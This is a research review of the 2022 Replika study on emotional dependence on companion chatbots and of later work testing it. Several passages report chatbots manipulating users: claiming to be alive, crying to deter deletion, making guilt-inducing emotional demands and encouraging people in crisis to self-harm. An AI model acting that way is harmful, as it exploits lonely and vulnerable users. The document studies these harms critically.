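# The influence of Linnea Laestadius's Replika study on AI companion research

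## What the 2022 Replika study did and found

Replika is a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The Californian company Luka launched it in 2017. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) argued from posts in a Reddit forum that some users become emotionally dependent on Replika, much as people do on a partner, and that this dependence harms their mental health. *New Media & Society* published the article online in December 2022 and in print in October 2024. Researchers have since tested, extended and disputed its account of dependence, and writers on AI ethics and policy have used it.

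Linnea Laestadius was then an associate professor of public health policy at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. People in that field study how laws, institutions and industries affect the health of populations, and much of the article accordingly concerns how a company's design and pricing decisions affect users who were already struggling. Her co-authors were the sociologist Celeste Campos-Castillo, who had earlier studied what makes people feel they are interacting with someone else, and three students, Andrea Bishop, Michael Gonzalez and Diana Illenčík.

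### Replika and the earlier research

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, was working on a chatbot for restaurant recommendations when her closest friend died after a car hit him. Metz (2020), in *Riding out quarantine with a chatbot friend*, recounts that she used his old text messages to make a chatbot that talked like him, and that Replika grew out of it. The magazine article *The Man of Your Dreams* (2023) describes the first version as looking "a lot like a therapy app". Users typed to a cartoon egg and could pay extra for conversations that Kuyda said clinical psychologists had designed. Many users wanted romance or sex, and by 2020 Luka had added relationship settings, voice calls and augmented reality. The pandemic then brought many new users. Metz reports half a million downloads in April 2020, and Lever (2020), in *Getting by in the pandemic with help from (virtual) friends*, put the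 total in early May at more than seven million.

Most of what researchers had published about these users was favourable. For *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), Ta, Griffith and colleagues downloaded 4,434 reviews from Google's app store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some form of social support. Of those, 77.1% mentioned companionship and 44.6% mentioned emotional support. Only 5.4% described anything negative, mainly replies that seemed eerily human or made no sense. The team also surveyed 66 users, about a third of whom reported no impact on their lives or were unsure of any. Ta and colleagues warned that satisfied users may have been more likely to write a review or answer a survey.

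In *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had already made friends with Replika, so the sample left out anyone who had tried it and formed no bond. The participants found the relationship rewarding and thought it improved their wellbeing, though some felt a stigma attached to it. Laestadius and colleagues note that both teams gathered their data by spring 2019, before Luka made the app more immersive and moved features that had been free to its paid tier, Replika Pro.

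Xie and Pentina raised the suspicion of dependence in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, which they presented at a conference in January 2022. Attachment theory began as an account of how children under threat seek closeness to a protective adult, and psychologists later extended it to friends and lovers. Nine of the 14 users Xie and Pentina interviewed felt some closeness or attachment to Replika. One showed signs of addiction and admitted that the hours he spent with the chatbot had harmed the rest of his life. Xie and Pentina called their study a pilot and left open how attachment turns into harm, a question Laestadius and her colleagues then took up.

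### How the team worked

In grounded theory, researchers build an explanation from qualitative material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They label small pieces of the material, compare the labels and merge them into broader categories until one category accounts for the rest. Laestadius and colleagues started with only the broad aim of understanding how Replika supports, or fails to support, people struggling with their mental health.

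On 14 April 2021, Laestadius and her colleagues searched a public archive of Reddit for posts in the forum r/Replika that contained any of several dozen keywords. The keywords included conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and schizophrenia, along with loneliness, therapy, suicide and self-injury. The team gave weight to conditions with a higher risk of self-harm or suicide when choosing them. The search returned 742 posts. Removing three duplicates and three posts whose writers had deleted the content left 736.

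Laestadius and Bishop then open-coded 90 posts, giving each incident in the text a short label that stayed close to what the writer described. From these labels they made more general focused codes, which Bishop applied to every post, comparing new passages with earlier ones. Before each weekly meeting, Laestadius and Gonzalez independently coded another 20 of the posts Bishop had coded, and the three discussed posts until they agreed. The final codebook had more than 70 focused codes, most of which named an action, such as "Missing Replika" or "Replika making threats". Settling differences by discussion is normal in this kind of work, but it means readers have no figure for how often the coders disagreed at first.

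The team searched for words like "alone" and "cutting", which also appear in posts that have nothing to do with mental health, and excluded 154 such posts. The final sample was 582 posts from 500 usernames, running from June 2017 to April 2021. Of these, 218 reported negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 reported positive ones. Some posts reported both, so more than 220 reported neither.

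The study's figure of 218 out of 582 posts (37%) cannot be used to estimate the share of Replika users who come to harm. The keyword search selected people writing about mental illness, loneliness or suicide, and left out contented users who wrote about other things. The study also counted posts rather than people, so one unhappy person could be counted several times. The forum had 36,800 members in late 2021, when Replika had roughly ten million users. People choose whether to post, and they post more when something has gone wrong. Distraught posts rose after every major software update, for example. Laestadius and colleagues acknowledge that stories from the forum may differ from those of the average user, and they leave the question of prevalence to later research.

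The same caution applies to comparing this result with the 5.4% of reviews that Ta and colleagues found to be negative. They kept only reviews that mentioned support, which tilted their sample towards benefit, while the 2022 study's search terms tilted its sample towards harm. The gap between 5.4% and 37% is therefore very weak evidence about whether Replika got worse between 2019 and 2021. The Reddit posts can show that certain experiences occur and what they are like for the people who have them.

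### From unmet need to dependence

Because so many of the codes concerned harm, Laestadius and colleagues made emotional dependence their core category. They took the term from research on couples, where it means an excessive and dysfunctional attachment to a partner that continues even though the person sees the relationship as bad. In the Replika study, it means the same kind of attachment to the chatbot, with a wish to keep using it despite distress or other bad consequences.

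Users said in their posts that they had turned to Replika because of loneliness, anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts, and from January 2020 some mentioned the pandemic. Lonely users mostly said they had been lonely before they found the app, and they seldom blamed it for their loneliness. Many of them had little human company to lose, so the usual worry that companion chatbots displace it applies less to them. Xie and Pentina also found in interviews that loneliness was the most common reason for downloading the app. Both findings rely on people's own recollections, however, and neither rules out that heavy use kept some of them lonely for longer.

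The support also had to work, at least in part. Several posters who had been suicidal wrote that talking to Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Posters credited the companionship, such as having a chatbot that listened without judging or spending an evening pretending to hike and have dinner together. Few credited the app's mental health exercises. Replika could become the only source of such comfort for someone with nobody else to rely on, and Laestadius and her colleagues think this lack of alternatives helped make attachment excessive.

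The third factor was that Replika appeared to have a mind and to need something from users in return. It generated messages that described it as "real" and "alive", gave it a family history and troubles of its own, and told users that it had missed them. When asked whether it was sentient, it could answer "I might be". Luka's advertising also promised that Replika "genuinely cares about you". Few posters seem to have been simply fooled. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. So feeling that the chatbot's affection is genuine seems to be enough for the mechanism to work, even without a settled belief that the chatbot is conscious.

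This led to what the authors call role-taking, in which the user adopts the chatbot's point of view, as if it had needs and feelings that the user must attend to. Their clearest case is a poster who worried about being "addicted" to Replika but, in the same post, felt guilty about not talking to it enough and imagined it sitting by a phone, waiting. Another user told Replika they planned to delete it, and the chatbot "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

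Laestadius and her colleagues distinguish these cases from technology dependence, in which people keep using a device or service despite harm, because role-taking involves believing that the chatbot has needs of its own. They acknowledge that the two conditions have much in common, since people with either continue past the point of harm, and earlier research had found that people prone to one are often prone to the other. But the questionnaires psychologists use to measure dependence on the internet or social media have no items about the technology's interests, because users don't think it has any. If the researchers are right, a therapist helping someone leave a chatbot should borrow from treatments for unhealthy human attachments and expect the chatbot's messages to discourage the user from leaving.

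Xie and Pentina had already found signs that users felt responsible for Replika. Many of their interviewees had comforted the chatbot when it seemed sad or apologised for a mistake, even though they knew it was a program. The 2022 study made this behaviour central to its explanation of harm.

The posts illustrate the sequence from need to dependence well, but it remains a hypothesis about cause. Each post usually describes one moment in one person's life, and Laestadius and her colleagues say the data do not allow a process model, meaning a tested account of which stage leads to which. They did not follow anyone from first loneliness through attachment to distress, but assembled the sequence from different people's posts. They could not check diagnoses or ages, and they had no comparison group of lonely people who had never used Replika.

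### Three routes to harm

Laestadius and colleagues argue that once a user is dependent on the chatbot, its replies to their distress can cause harm. Some failures were small, such as changing the subject while a user was explaining a worry. At worst, Replika encouraged people in crisis to hurt themselves. Kuyda told Metz in 2020 that she worried the chatbot would not respond properly to someone who expressed suicidal thoughts. Some posters found the bad replies funny, but Laestadius and colleagues thought dependence made them harmful. One user on the verge of self-harm wrote of having no "real people" to talk to and of needing Replika to help, and its answers made things worse.

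The demands that Replika appeared to make were a second source of harm. Users called it "clingy" and "toxic", and some likened it to an abusive partner. It produced messages about its own depression, and people wore themselves out trying to console it. Others believed they had caused the problem, because they understood the chatbot to mirror its users. One felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend. Nothing practical kept these users from closing the app, and Laestadius and her colleagues treat their staying as a sign of dependence.

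The remaining route was through Luka's own decisions. Updates changed how the chatbots talked, and one user who didn't know about an update had assumed that "even their Replika" now hated them. The greatest disruption came in late 2020, when, according to posters, Luka moved many free features into the Pro subscription. Other sources support the change, though not its exact date. In May 2020, Lever described users choosing a friend, mentor or romantic partner and didn't mention a charge. By the time of their study, Xie and Pentina found that the free version offered only "friend". In an undated reply to a complaint on the App Store page for *Replika*, Luka confirmed that it had moved "romantic role-play & romantic options to Pro".

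Some posters defended the paywall, saying the company had to earn money, but more described serious distress. Several were struggling and could not afford Pro, and some of them mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One cried themselves to sleep over losing the only friend who would never leave. Users distinguished Replika the product from the companion they had named and shaped, which they saw as a fellow victim. One accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people, a word users used again when Luka restricted erotic chat in February 2023.

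The three routes do not depend equally on role-taking, the study's central idea. Guilt over a chatbot's supposed depression makes little sense without it. But people can grieve at a paywall whether or not they thought the chatbot had needs, because they can mourn the loss of anything that comforted them. A cruel reply can also hurt someone who regards the chatbot as a mere tool but has nowhere else to turn. The case for a distinct kind of dependence therefore rests mostly on the chatbot's demands and users' guilt about deleting it. The posts about bad replies and the paywall would fit a simpler explanation, that people were relying on an unreliable service.

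### Too human and not human enough

The title sorts these harms into two kinds. Replika was too human because it was demanding and emotional. It was not human enough because it answered people in crisis in ways few friends would, and because a company could alter it at will. Ta and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this contrast in app reviews, where some users found Replika disturbingly lifelike and others complained of nonsensical messages.

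Developers can work on some of these problems directly. Laestadius and colleagues think a better language model could stop the dangerous replies, and that the chatbot's emotional demands are not inherent, since a chatbot has no needs. They are much less sure that anyone can remove the risk of dependence and keep the comfort, because both seem to come from the chatbot's imitation of a person. Their evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis with Mitsuku, a more predictable chatbot that could not draw on a shared history with its users. Those users did not become friends with it, so they presumably got neither the benefit nor the harm. On access, Laestadius and colleagues only ask whether a company owes anything to people who have formed a relationship with its product. Their data end in April 2021, a few months after the paywall, which is too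 soon to show whether the people who lost a companion that winter recovered, paid or found another.

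## How later studies of users' accounts used and revised its idea of dependence

Later researchers have cited the 2022 study for evidence that companion chatbots can harm people, a definition of emotional dependence, the idea of role-taking, and reports of distress after a company changes its chatbot. Three papers from 2026 together cover all four uses, and each departs in some way from what the study reported.

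In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) quote the phrase "excessive and dysfunctional attachment" from the 2022 study's definition of dependence, then revise the idea behind it. Two of the three worked on the original study, so they are developing their own concept. They also cite the study, together with another work, for harms such as users "engaging in risky behaviors requested by the chatbot". The 2022 article supports the weaker claim that Replika encouraged dangerous behaviour. Laestadius and colleagues did not report that anyone did what it suggested.

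*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026), which proposes an ethics of relationships between people and AI, cites the study for role-taking. It describes the idea and the data behind it correctly, but presents both as part of Replika's crisis of February 2023, when Luka removed erotic chat after an order from Italy's data protection authority. The introduction also cites the study for the claim that Italy banned the app "after users reported emotional dependence and grief". But the study went online two months before the ban, and its data end in April 2021. Pasandi and Pasandi date it to 2024, when it appeared in print, which may explain the mistake. The claim also conflicts with their later account, in which the grief follows the regulator's intervention.

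Pasandi and Pasandi also make smaller errors. They cite the article for Replika having 25 million users by 2023 and charging $19.99 a month, but it reports over 10 million users in 2022 and gives no price. They also credit it with finding that Replika served as a "safe haven" and a "secure base". The article never uses these terms from attachment theory, which they elsewhere attribute to Xie and Pentina.

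Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that lonely people now take advice from language models when nobody is clearly answerable for it. They cite the 2022 study for the loss users felt when company policies or technical changes disrupted a relationship. This fairly describes one of the study's three routes to harm, but it leaves out role-taking, and with it the users who were worn out by Replika's emotional demands. They also put the words "intimate, understanding and always present" in quotation marks as users' experience of Replika, but those words do not appear in the 2022 article. The misquotation makes "too human" in the study's title sound like praise, when it refers to Replika's emotional demands.

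Research on the subject has spread well beyond Replika. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) identified 3,137 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and kept 119. Dependence was the largest of their five categories, with 36 articles. They report that problematic use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlation doesn't show which comes first. Two of the most detailed recent studies of users' accounts do not cite the 2022 study, so any findings they share with it count as independent evidence.

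### Teenagers on Character.AI

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities and characters they create. The users who wrote the posts stated or clearly implied that they were 13 to 17 years old.

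They searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for terms such as "addict", "obsess", "attach", "craving" and "unhealthy". Removing duplicates and deleted posts left 5,535. Most Reddit accounts do not show an age, so they used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to pick out posts whose text indicated a teenage writer. On a trial of 100 posts, its choices agreed fairly well with those of one researcher (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The model kept 497 posts, and a manual check reduced these to the final 318, from 291 accounts.

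The teenagers' reasons for starting to use Character.AI resemble those in the Replika posts. In 39 posts, teenagers described it as a way of coping with stress or distress. They mentioned loneliness or isolation in 24 posts and support with mental health in 13. Creative writing (10) and boredom (8) were less common reasons. Some teenagers had made bots to stand in for a parent, and one of them asked the forum whether this was healthy.

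One researcher coded the posts against the six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. Salience means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts, and mood modification means using it to change how one feels. Tolerance means needing more of it for the same effect, and withdrawal means feeling bad without it. Conflict means clashes with other parts of life or with the person's own wish to stop, and relapse means going back after quitting.

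Conflict was the most common category. In 60 posts (19%), users expressed frustration at being unable to cut down, and in 40 (13%) they described putting Character.AI before everything else, including one teenager who had skipped classes to use it. Under salience, 43 posts described attachment to the bots and 24 described damaged relationships or growing isolation. Fifteen posts described a relapse. Only 13 posts were counted as mood modification, which is probably too low because the 39 posts about coping describe much the same thing. There was little evidence of tolerance. In 13 posts, users said their use had started innocently and become serious, and in five they reported needing more time or deeper engagement.

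The posts about the bots themselves come closest to the 2022 findings. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased every quotation to protect the writers. In one post, a teenager who had deleted the app still thought about the characters every day and added, "I feel like I abandoned them." Another could not sleep for fear that a bot lover would be gone by morning, and described begging him not to leave: "We're both terrified." This is a clear case of role-taking, because the writer attributes fear to the bot. The team coded for shame about one's own use but not for guilt towards a bot or the belief that it had needs, so their study shows that role-taking occurs among teenagers on a second platform but not how often.

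The withdrawal posts are harder to interpret. Twenty-two of them concerned updates, new restrictions or deleted characters, and only five concerned lingering thoughts after quitting. Withdrawal normally refers to what people feel when they stop doing something, but many of these teenagers had not chosen to stop. They were upset because the company had changed or removed a character. Laestadius and colleagues treated the same reaction as distress at disrupted access and compared it with the separation anxiety of someone dependent on a partner. Six posts described trying similar services, and one of these writers regretted leaving behind the bot they cared about most. That regret favours the interpretation of Laestadius and colleagues, because someone who mainly craved the activity should have found another service an easier substitute.

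When the team collected its data, Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union. It began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Namvarpour and colleagues point to press reports of distress among teenagers who lost access, and argue that sudden bans can harm those who rely on a bot every day. They would rather have designers make leaving easier by adding natural stopping points to conversations and letting users save them. Their own data only partly support this view, since restrictions did reduce some people's use. In seventeen posts, users said that tighter filters had made the bots so dull that they gave up or lost interest. Namvarpour and colleagues reply that the filters drove these users away without meeting the needs that had brought them there.

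### Dependence without a companion

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of users in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. They explain the appeal of chatbots by comparing them to a genie that gives people exactly what they want, in almost unlimited variety, for very little effort.

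Of the 334 entries, 197 reported symptoms. Salience appeared in 109 of these (55%), conflict in 63 (32%), relapse in 45 (23%), withdrawal in 38 (19%) and mood modification in 28 (14%). Tolerance is not among the symptoms counted, and the Character.AI study includes only a handful of posts about it, so neither study offers much evidence that users need more and more use to get the same effect.

Shen and colleagues then sorted the entries by main type. The largest group, with 125 entries, was "Escapist Roleplay", in which people became absorbed in stories and invented worlds. "Pseudosocial Companion" had 86 entries and covered emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. "Epistemic Rabbit Hole" had 13 and covered people drawn mainly to seeking information. The rest did not give enough detail to classify or fell outside these types. The sorting required judgement, since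 a person can love a character and also be absorbed in the story.

The companion group looks most like the people in the 2022 study. Loneliness was the most common background factor, and intimate relationships were the main attraction. Eleven entries in this group described emotional manipulation through the chatbot's humanlike behaviour. Shen and colleagues also reproduce Character.AI's account-deletion message, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". Laestadius and colleagues had expected the chatbot itself to make such appeals to stay, but the company built this one into its account settings.

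Most of the classified cases, however, were not mainly about companionship. One user had built a fantasy world in which they controlled everything and no problems existed, and role-taking seems to add little to an explanation of that. Four entries even counted against it, because their writers liked knowing that AI cannot be hurt. One explained that a chatbot, unlike a person, could not be disappointed or permanently harmed. Four entries are very few, but they suggest that people can come to rely on a chatbot for emotional relief because it has no needs. Role-taking may explain why some users feel guilty about leaving, but not every kind of dependence requires it.

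### A partner, an addiction or neither

Whether dependence is described as an addiction or a painful relationship matters for treatment, because methods for controlling a habit may be enough for an addiction but not for a painful relationship. Shen and colleagues found signs that different approaches suit different users, and that substitute activities may work better for people absorbed in roleplay.

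The evidence for addiction comes mainly from people's accounts of losing control. Teenagers described deleting and reinstalling Character.AI, sometimes many times, as well as lost sleep, falling grades and abandoned hobbies. The 2022 study contains much less about failed attempts to quit. Some of this difference comes from the search terms, since each team was likely to find more of what it searched for. Namvarpour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues looked for posts using the word "addiction" or related terms, while the 2022 team searched for posts about mental health.

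Coding the posts against a ready-made list can show that people's accounts fit the components of addiction, but not that addiction explains those accounts better than a painful attachment would. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that the model "may have oversimplified the complex emotional dynamics at play" and recommend comparing it with attachment theory. They also note that two-way conversation and simulated intimacy set chatbots apart from games and social media, which is close to the argument of the 2022 study. Shen and colleagues are more confident, presenting their results as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon, in answer to critics who see too little proof of real impairment. Their entries do contain accounts of impairment, but they cannot settle whether addiction is the right word, because the researchers narrowed the sample during coding to people who reported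 being addicted.

Reviewers have not agreed on how to classify dependence. Diel and colleagues treat "addiction and emotional dependence" as a single item and list it under both psychiatric harms and harms to relationships.

In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. The reviewers found that the studies did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. By their standard, an attached person must want to stay close to the other, turn to them in distress, feel distressed at separation and use them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance is not enough by itself. Problematic use requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued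 use despite conflict and harm. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement, and complain that researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences.

The review found no proof of attachment or addiction in its 12 studies, but this is weak evidence that they do not occur. The selection of studies was not exhaustive, and the team had to verify its sources afterwards because the records of the original database search had not survived. The review also combined evidence on physical robots, scripted chatbots and newer language models, though it analysed them separately.

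The review's criticism still applies to the 2022 study, whether or not that study was among the 12. The Replika posts contain clear examples of people seeking closeness, turning to the chatbot in distress and suffering when they lost it. There is less evidence that Replika served as a secure base, though some users said it had improved their social skills with other people. These examples also come from different users, so they do not show that any one person met all four conditions. But Laestadius and colleagues did not need to show attachment in this full sense, because their definition of dependence is based on wanting to continue despite distress or harm. Impram and Szabo's team also accept continued use despite harm as a sign of problematic use. The review therefore casts more doubt on the comparison with human attachment than on the behaviour that the 2022 study described.

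### Dependence as a lack of alternatives

Campos-Castillo and colleagues approach the problem through power-dependence theory, a sociological account of why one person has power over another. According to the theory, the fewer other sources you have for a resource, the more you depend on the person who provides it, and the more power that person has over you. For example, if a friend wants company at a concert and you would rather stay at home, you are more likely to go if you have few other friends, because you depend more on this one for companionship.

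They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. A user gets companionship and support from Replika, and values it more if no person can provide them. This makes a general prediction out of an observation from the 2022 posts, that some users had no human to rely on. They also redefine emotional dependency as a continuum on which ordinary reliance is not necessarily a problem. People become "emotionally dependent" only past a threshold, and a practical sign of passing it is finding it hard to stop despite experiencing harm.

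The new account also reconsiders role-taking, which the 2022 study treated as a cause of dependence. Campos-Castillo and colleagues still think that chatbots encourage it by simulating emotions, but add that people with less power in a relationship are generally more inclined to take the other's perspective. Role-taking may therefore be partly a result of dependence. That would help explain why people who say a chatbot is not real can still feel guilty about neglecting it.

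This answers the objection that researchers are turning ordinary companionship into a disorder, since most of the continuum lies below the threshold. It is also compatible with the wide spectrum that Impram and Szabo's team describe. The 2022 study could not establish what drives dependence, and this partly fills that gap with a testable prediction. The Character.AI posts offer some early support. In eighteen of them, the writers reported using it less once they made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities, and one teenager saw no reason to roleplay with a bot after getting a boyfriend.

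The threshold also does not distinguish a bad relationship from addiction, since difficulty stopping despite harm is a sign of both. Campos-Castillo and colleagues leave later research to determine how few alternatives are too few. Their argument treats conversation with a chatbot as an exchange in which users believe they give something back. That describes the Replika users who felt guilty well, but not the people who were drawn to chatbots because AI cannot be hurt.

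It is also unclear whether isolation causes dependence or results from it. Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose that chatbots should teach social skills and direct users to local groups, on the assumption that more human company will reduce dependence. But 24 of the Character.AI posts described relationships that suffered as use increased. One teenager had stopped answering the friend who first showed them the app. That teenager had an alternative to the chatbot at first and lost it through using the chatbot, so counting someone's friends at a single moment could not show whether isolation or dependence was the cause.

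## What surveys, app changes and randomised trials show about its claims

The 2022 study suggested that disrupted access causes distress, that continued use harms some people, and that the chatbot's apparent humanness helps explain both. It drew on users' accounts of their own lives, which can suggest what harmed them but can't show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have since examined these claims with before-and-after comparisons, surveys and randomised trials, though none of the studies discussed here measured role-taking itself.

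### The removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that the app gave minors access to sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide without warning. Chatbots that had previously joined in now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

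In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the removal as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, then searched them for expressions of mental distress such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Four of the 3,072 posts written before the change contained such expressions (0.13%), compared with 63 of the 9,721 written after it (0.65%).

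The share rose fivefold, but from a very low base, and searching for a list of phrases can pick up posts that have little to do with mental health. When the team read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 blamed them on changes to Replika. Negative posts of all kinds were far more common, rising from about 23 a day to 141, and posts containing the word "refund" went from three to 321.

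De Freitas and colleagues also compared the tone of the posts with that of posts from the same weeks of 2022 and from the weeks around a different update in June 2023. Neither period showed a similar turn towards negative posts, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the reaction. They don't report the same comparisons for mental health. Posts per day also quadrupled, so many of the February posts may have come from people who rarely posted before. The team acknowledges that this part of its work is correlational.

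The researchers tested cause and effect in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants imagined an update that left their companion unchanged. Others imagined that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 8 in the first group and 51 in the second. Being able to go back to the old version reduced the second figure only to 39.

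Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the imagined coldness must have caused the difference in answers. But the answers were predictions about an invented event. The team also asked about mourning, the value of the app and whether the companion still seemed the same, not about depression or anxiety. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that changing a chatbot can cause grief than to the claim that it damages mental health.

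Another of their experiments helps address a doubt about the 2022 study, that users upset by the paywall might simply have been customers of an unreliable service. The team asked some participants to imagine that their companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. These participants agreed that the app had become more capable, yet their expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 21 among people who imagined only better language skills and 14 among people told that nothing had changed. Losing a service cannot explain this result, because the imagined update removed no features. The participants seem to have minded what the update meant for the relationship, though they could mind this without believing that the chatbot needed anything from them.

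A survey of 120 Replika users supports the same conclusion. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app, but to mourn Replika more. Of the losses in the survey, they expected to mourn only a pet more than Replika. Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit participants in the company's official forums, so these users were probably more devoted than most.

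De Freitas and colleagues cite the 2022 study for the concern that dependent users may suffer when a chatbot changes, then dismiss it and similar work as "purely anecdotal". They are right that it could not establish cause, as Laestadius and colleagues had said. But "anecdotal" is too dismissive a term for a systematic analysis of 582 posts, and their own evidence about what happened in February 2023 also comes from Reddit. They went further than the earlier study mainly by adding a comparison over time and a set of experiments. The posts they analysed end on 28 February, before Luka restored the feature, so they cannot show how long the distress lasted or whether getting the old chatbot back relieved it.

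### A year before and after

Continued use is harder to study than a sudden change because it has no obvious before and after. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the dividing line. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main forum between January 2023 and February 2025, then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that first post or comment.

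The team compared these people with users of forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general forums about films and cute animals. To make the groups more alike, the team matched people on how much they posted, the words they used and how often their earlier posts suggested distress. This left 1,984 Replika users.

Yuan and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of trends they share. They measured distress with software trained on posts from forums on topics such as depression and suicidal thoughts. The table gives the extra change among Replika users, in percentage points of their posts.

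| Posts classed as expressing | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Almost all the estimates point towards more distress, whichever comparison group is used, so the pattern is less likely to come from using chatbots in general or from an interest in technology.

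Yuan and colleagues also report that lonely language was, in relative terms, 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the comparison groups, but this gap comes mostly from a fall in the comparison groups. Lonely language fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in those groups and hardly changed among Replika users (an average change of 0.03). The difference counts as harm only if lonely language would also have fallen among Replika users without the app. The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because such language rose among Replika users while falling in all three comparison groups.

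The starting date causes further problems. Someone may use Replika for months before posting about it, so the "before" year can include a good deal of use. People may also join a forum because they have become more attached, or because something has gone wrong. Some of the distress may reflect disrupted access rather than ordinary use, because the team drew its users from a period that includes the February 2023 change. The later posts include those in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a normal topic, so people may have had the same feelings before but nowhere to write about them.

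Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish "true causality", since an event such as a bereavement could lead someone both to Replika and to despair. They also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, one of whom described how use might lead to isolation. This user no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was "enough for me", and after trying to put people first, ended up alone in bed, chatting to it. Another had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend and found that it helped. Both accounts rely on the user's own view of cause and effect, as the posts in the 2022 study did.

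They cite that study on how dependence on a chatbot resembles unhealthy human attachment, and on users' disappointment when a chatbot falls short. They did not measure dependence in the Reddit data, so their results describe what happens to people who use Replika but can't show whether dependence is the reason.

### Who uses a chatbot for company

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, examined what people used chatbots for as well as how much they used them. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these adults, 237 also donated their chats. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2022 study for its account of role-taking.

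In the study, 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Asking people only for their main reason would therefore miss much of this use.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots reported lower wellbeing than others (a regression coefficient of −0.48). The result was similar but weaker when they identified companionship use from people's descriptions or chats. Among people who gave companionship as their main reason, the gap was wider for those who used chatbots more intensely or confided in them more. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the team used descriptions instead. When it used chats,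 the pattern for intensity was not significant, and the team could not get a usable estimate for confiding. Across the whole sample, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, so the results do not support a general rule that more time with a chatbot is worse.

The team surveyed participants only once, so it is hard to tell whether low wellbeing came before or after chatbot use. Its wellbeing measure makes this harder, because three of the six questions concerned loneliness, social support and belonging. People who turn to a chatbot because they lack company would score badly on these even if the chatbot did them no harm.

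Campos-Castillo and colleagues argue that people depend on chatbots more when they have fewer alternatives. In the survey, participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot and confided in it more, but they did not use chatbots more intensely. Having few alternatives may therefore affect what people want from a chatbot more than how much they use it. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that companionship from a chatbot made up for the lower wellbeing of people with small social networks.

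### Whether seeming human makes the difference

Lonelier people may be more likely to choose companion chatbots, and random assignment avoids this problem. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They do not cite the 2022 study, so their trial is independent evidence.

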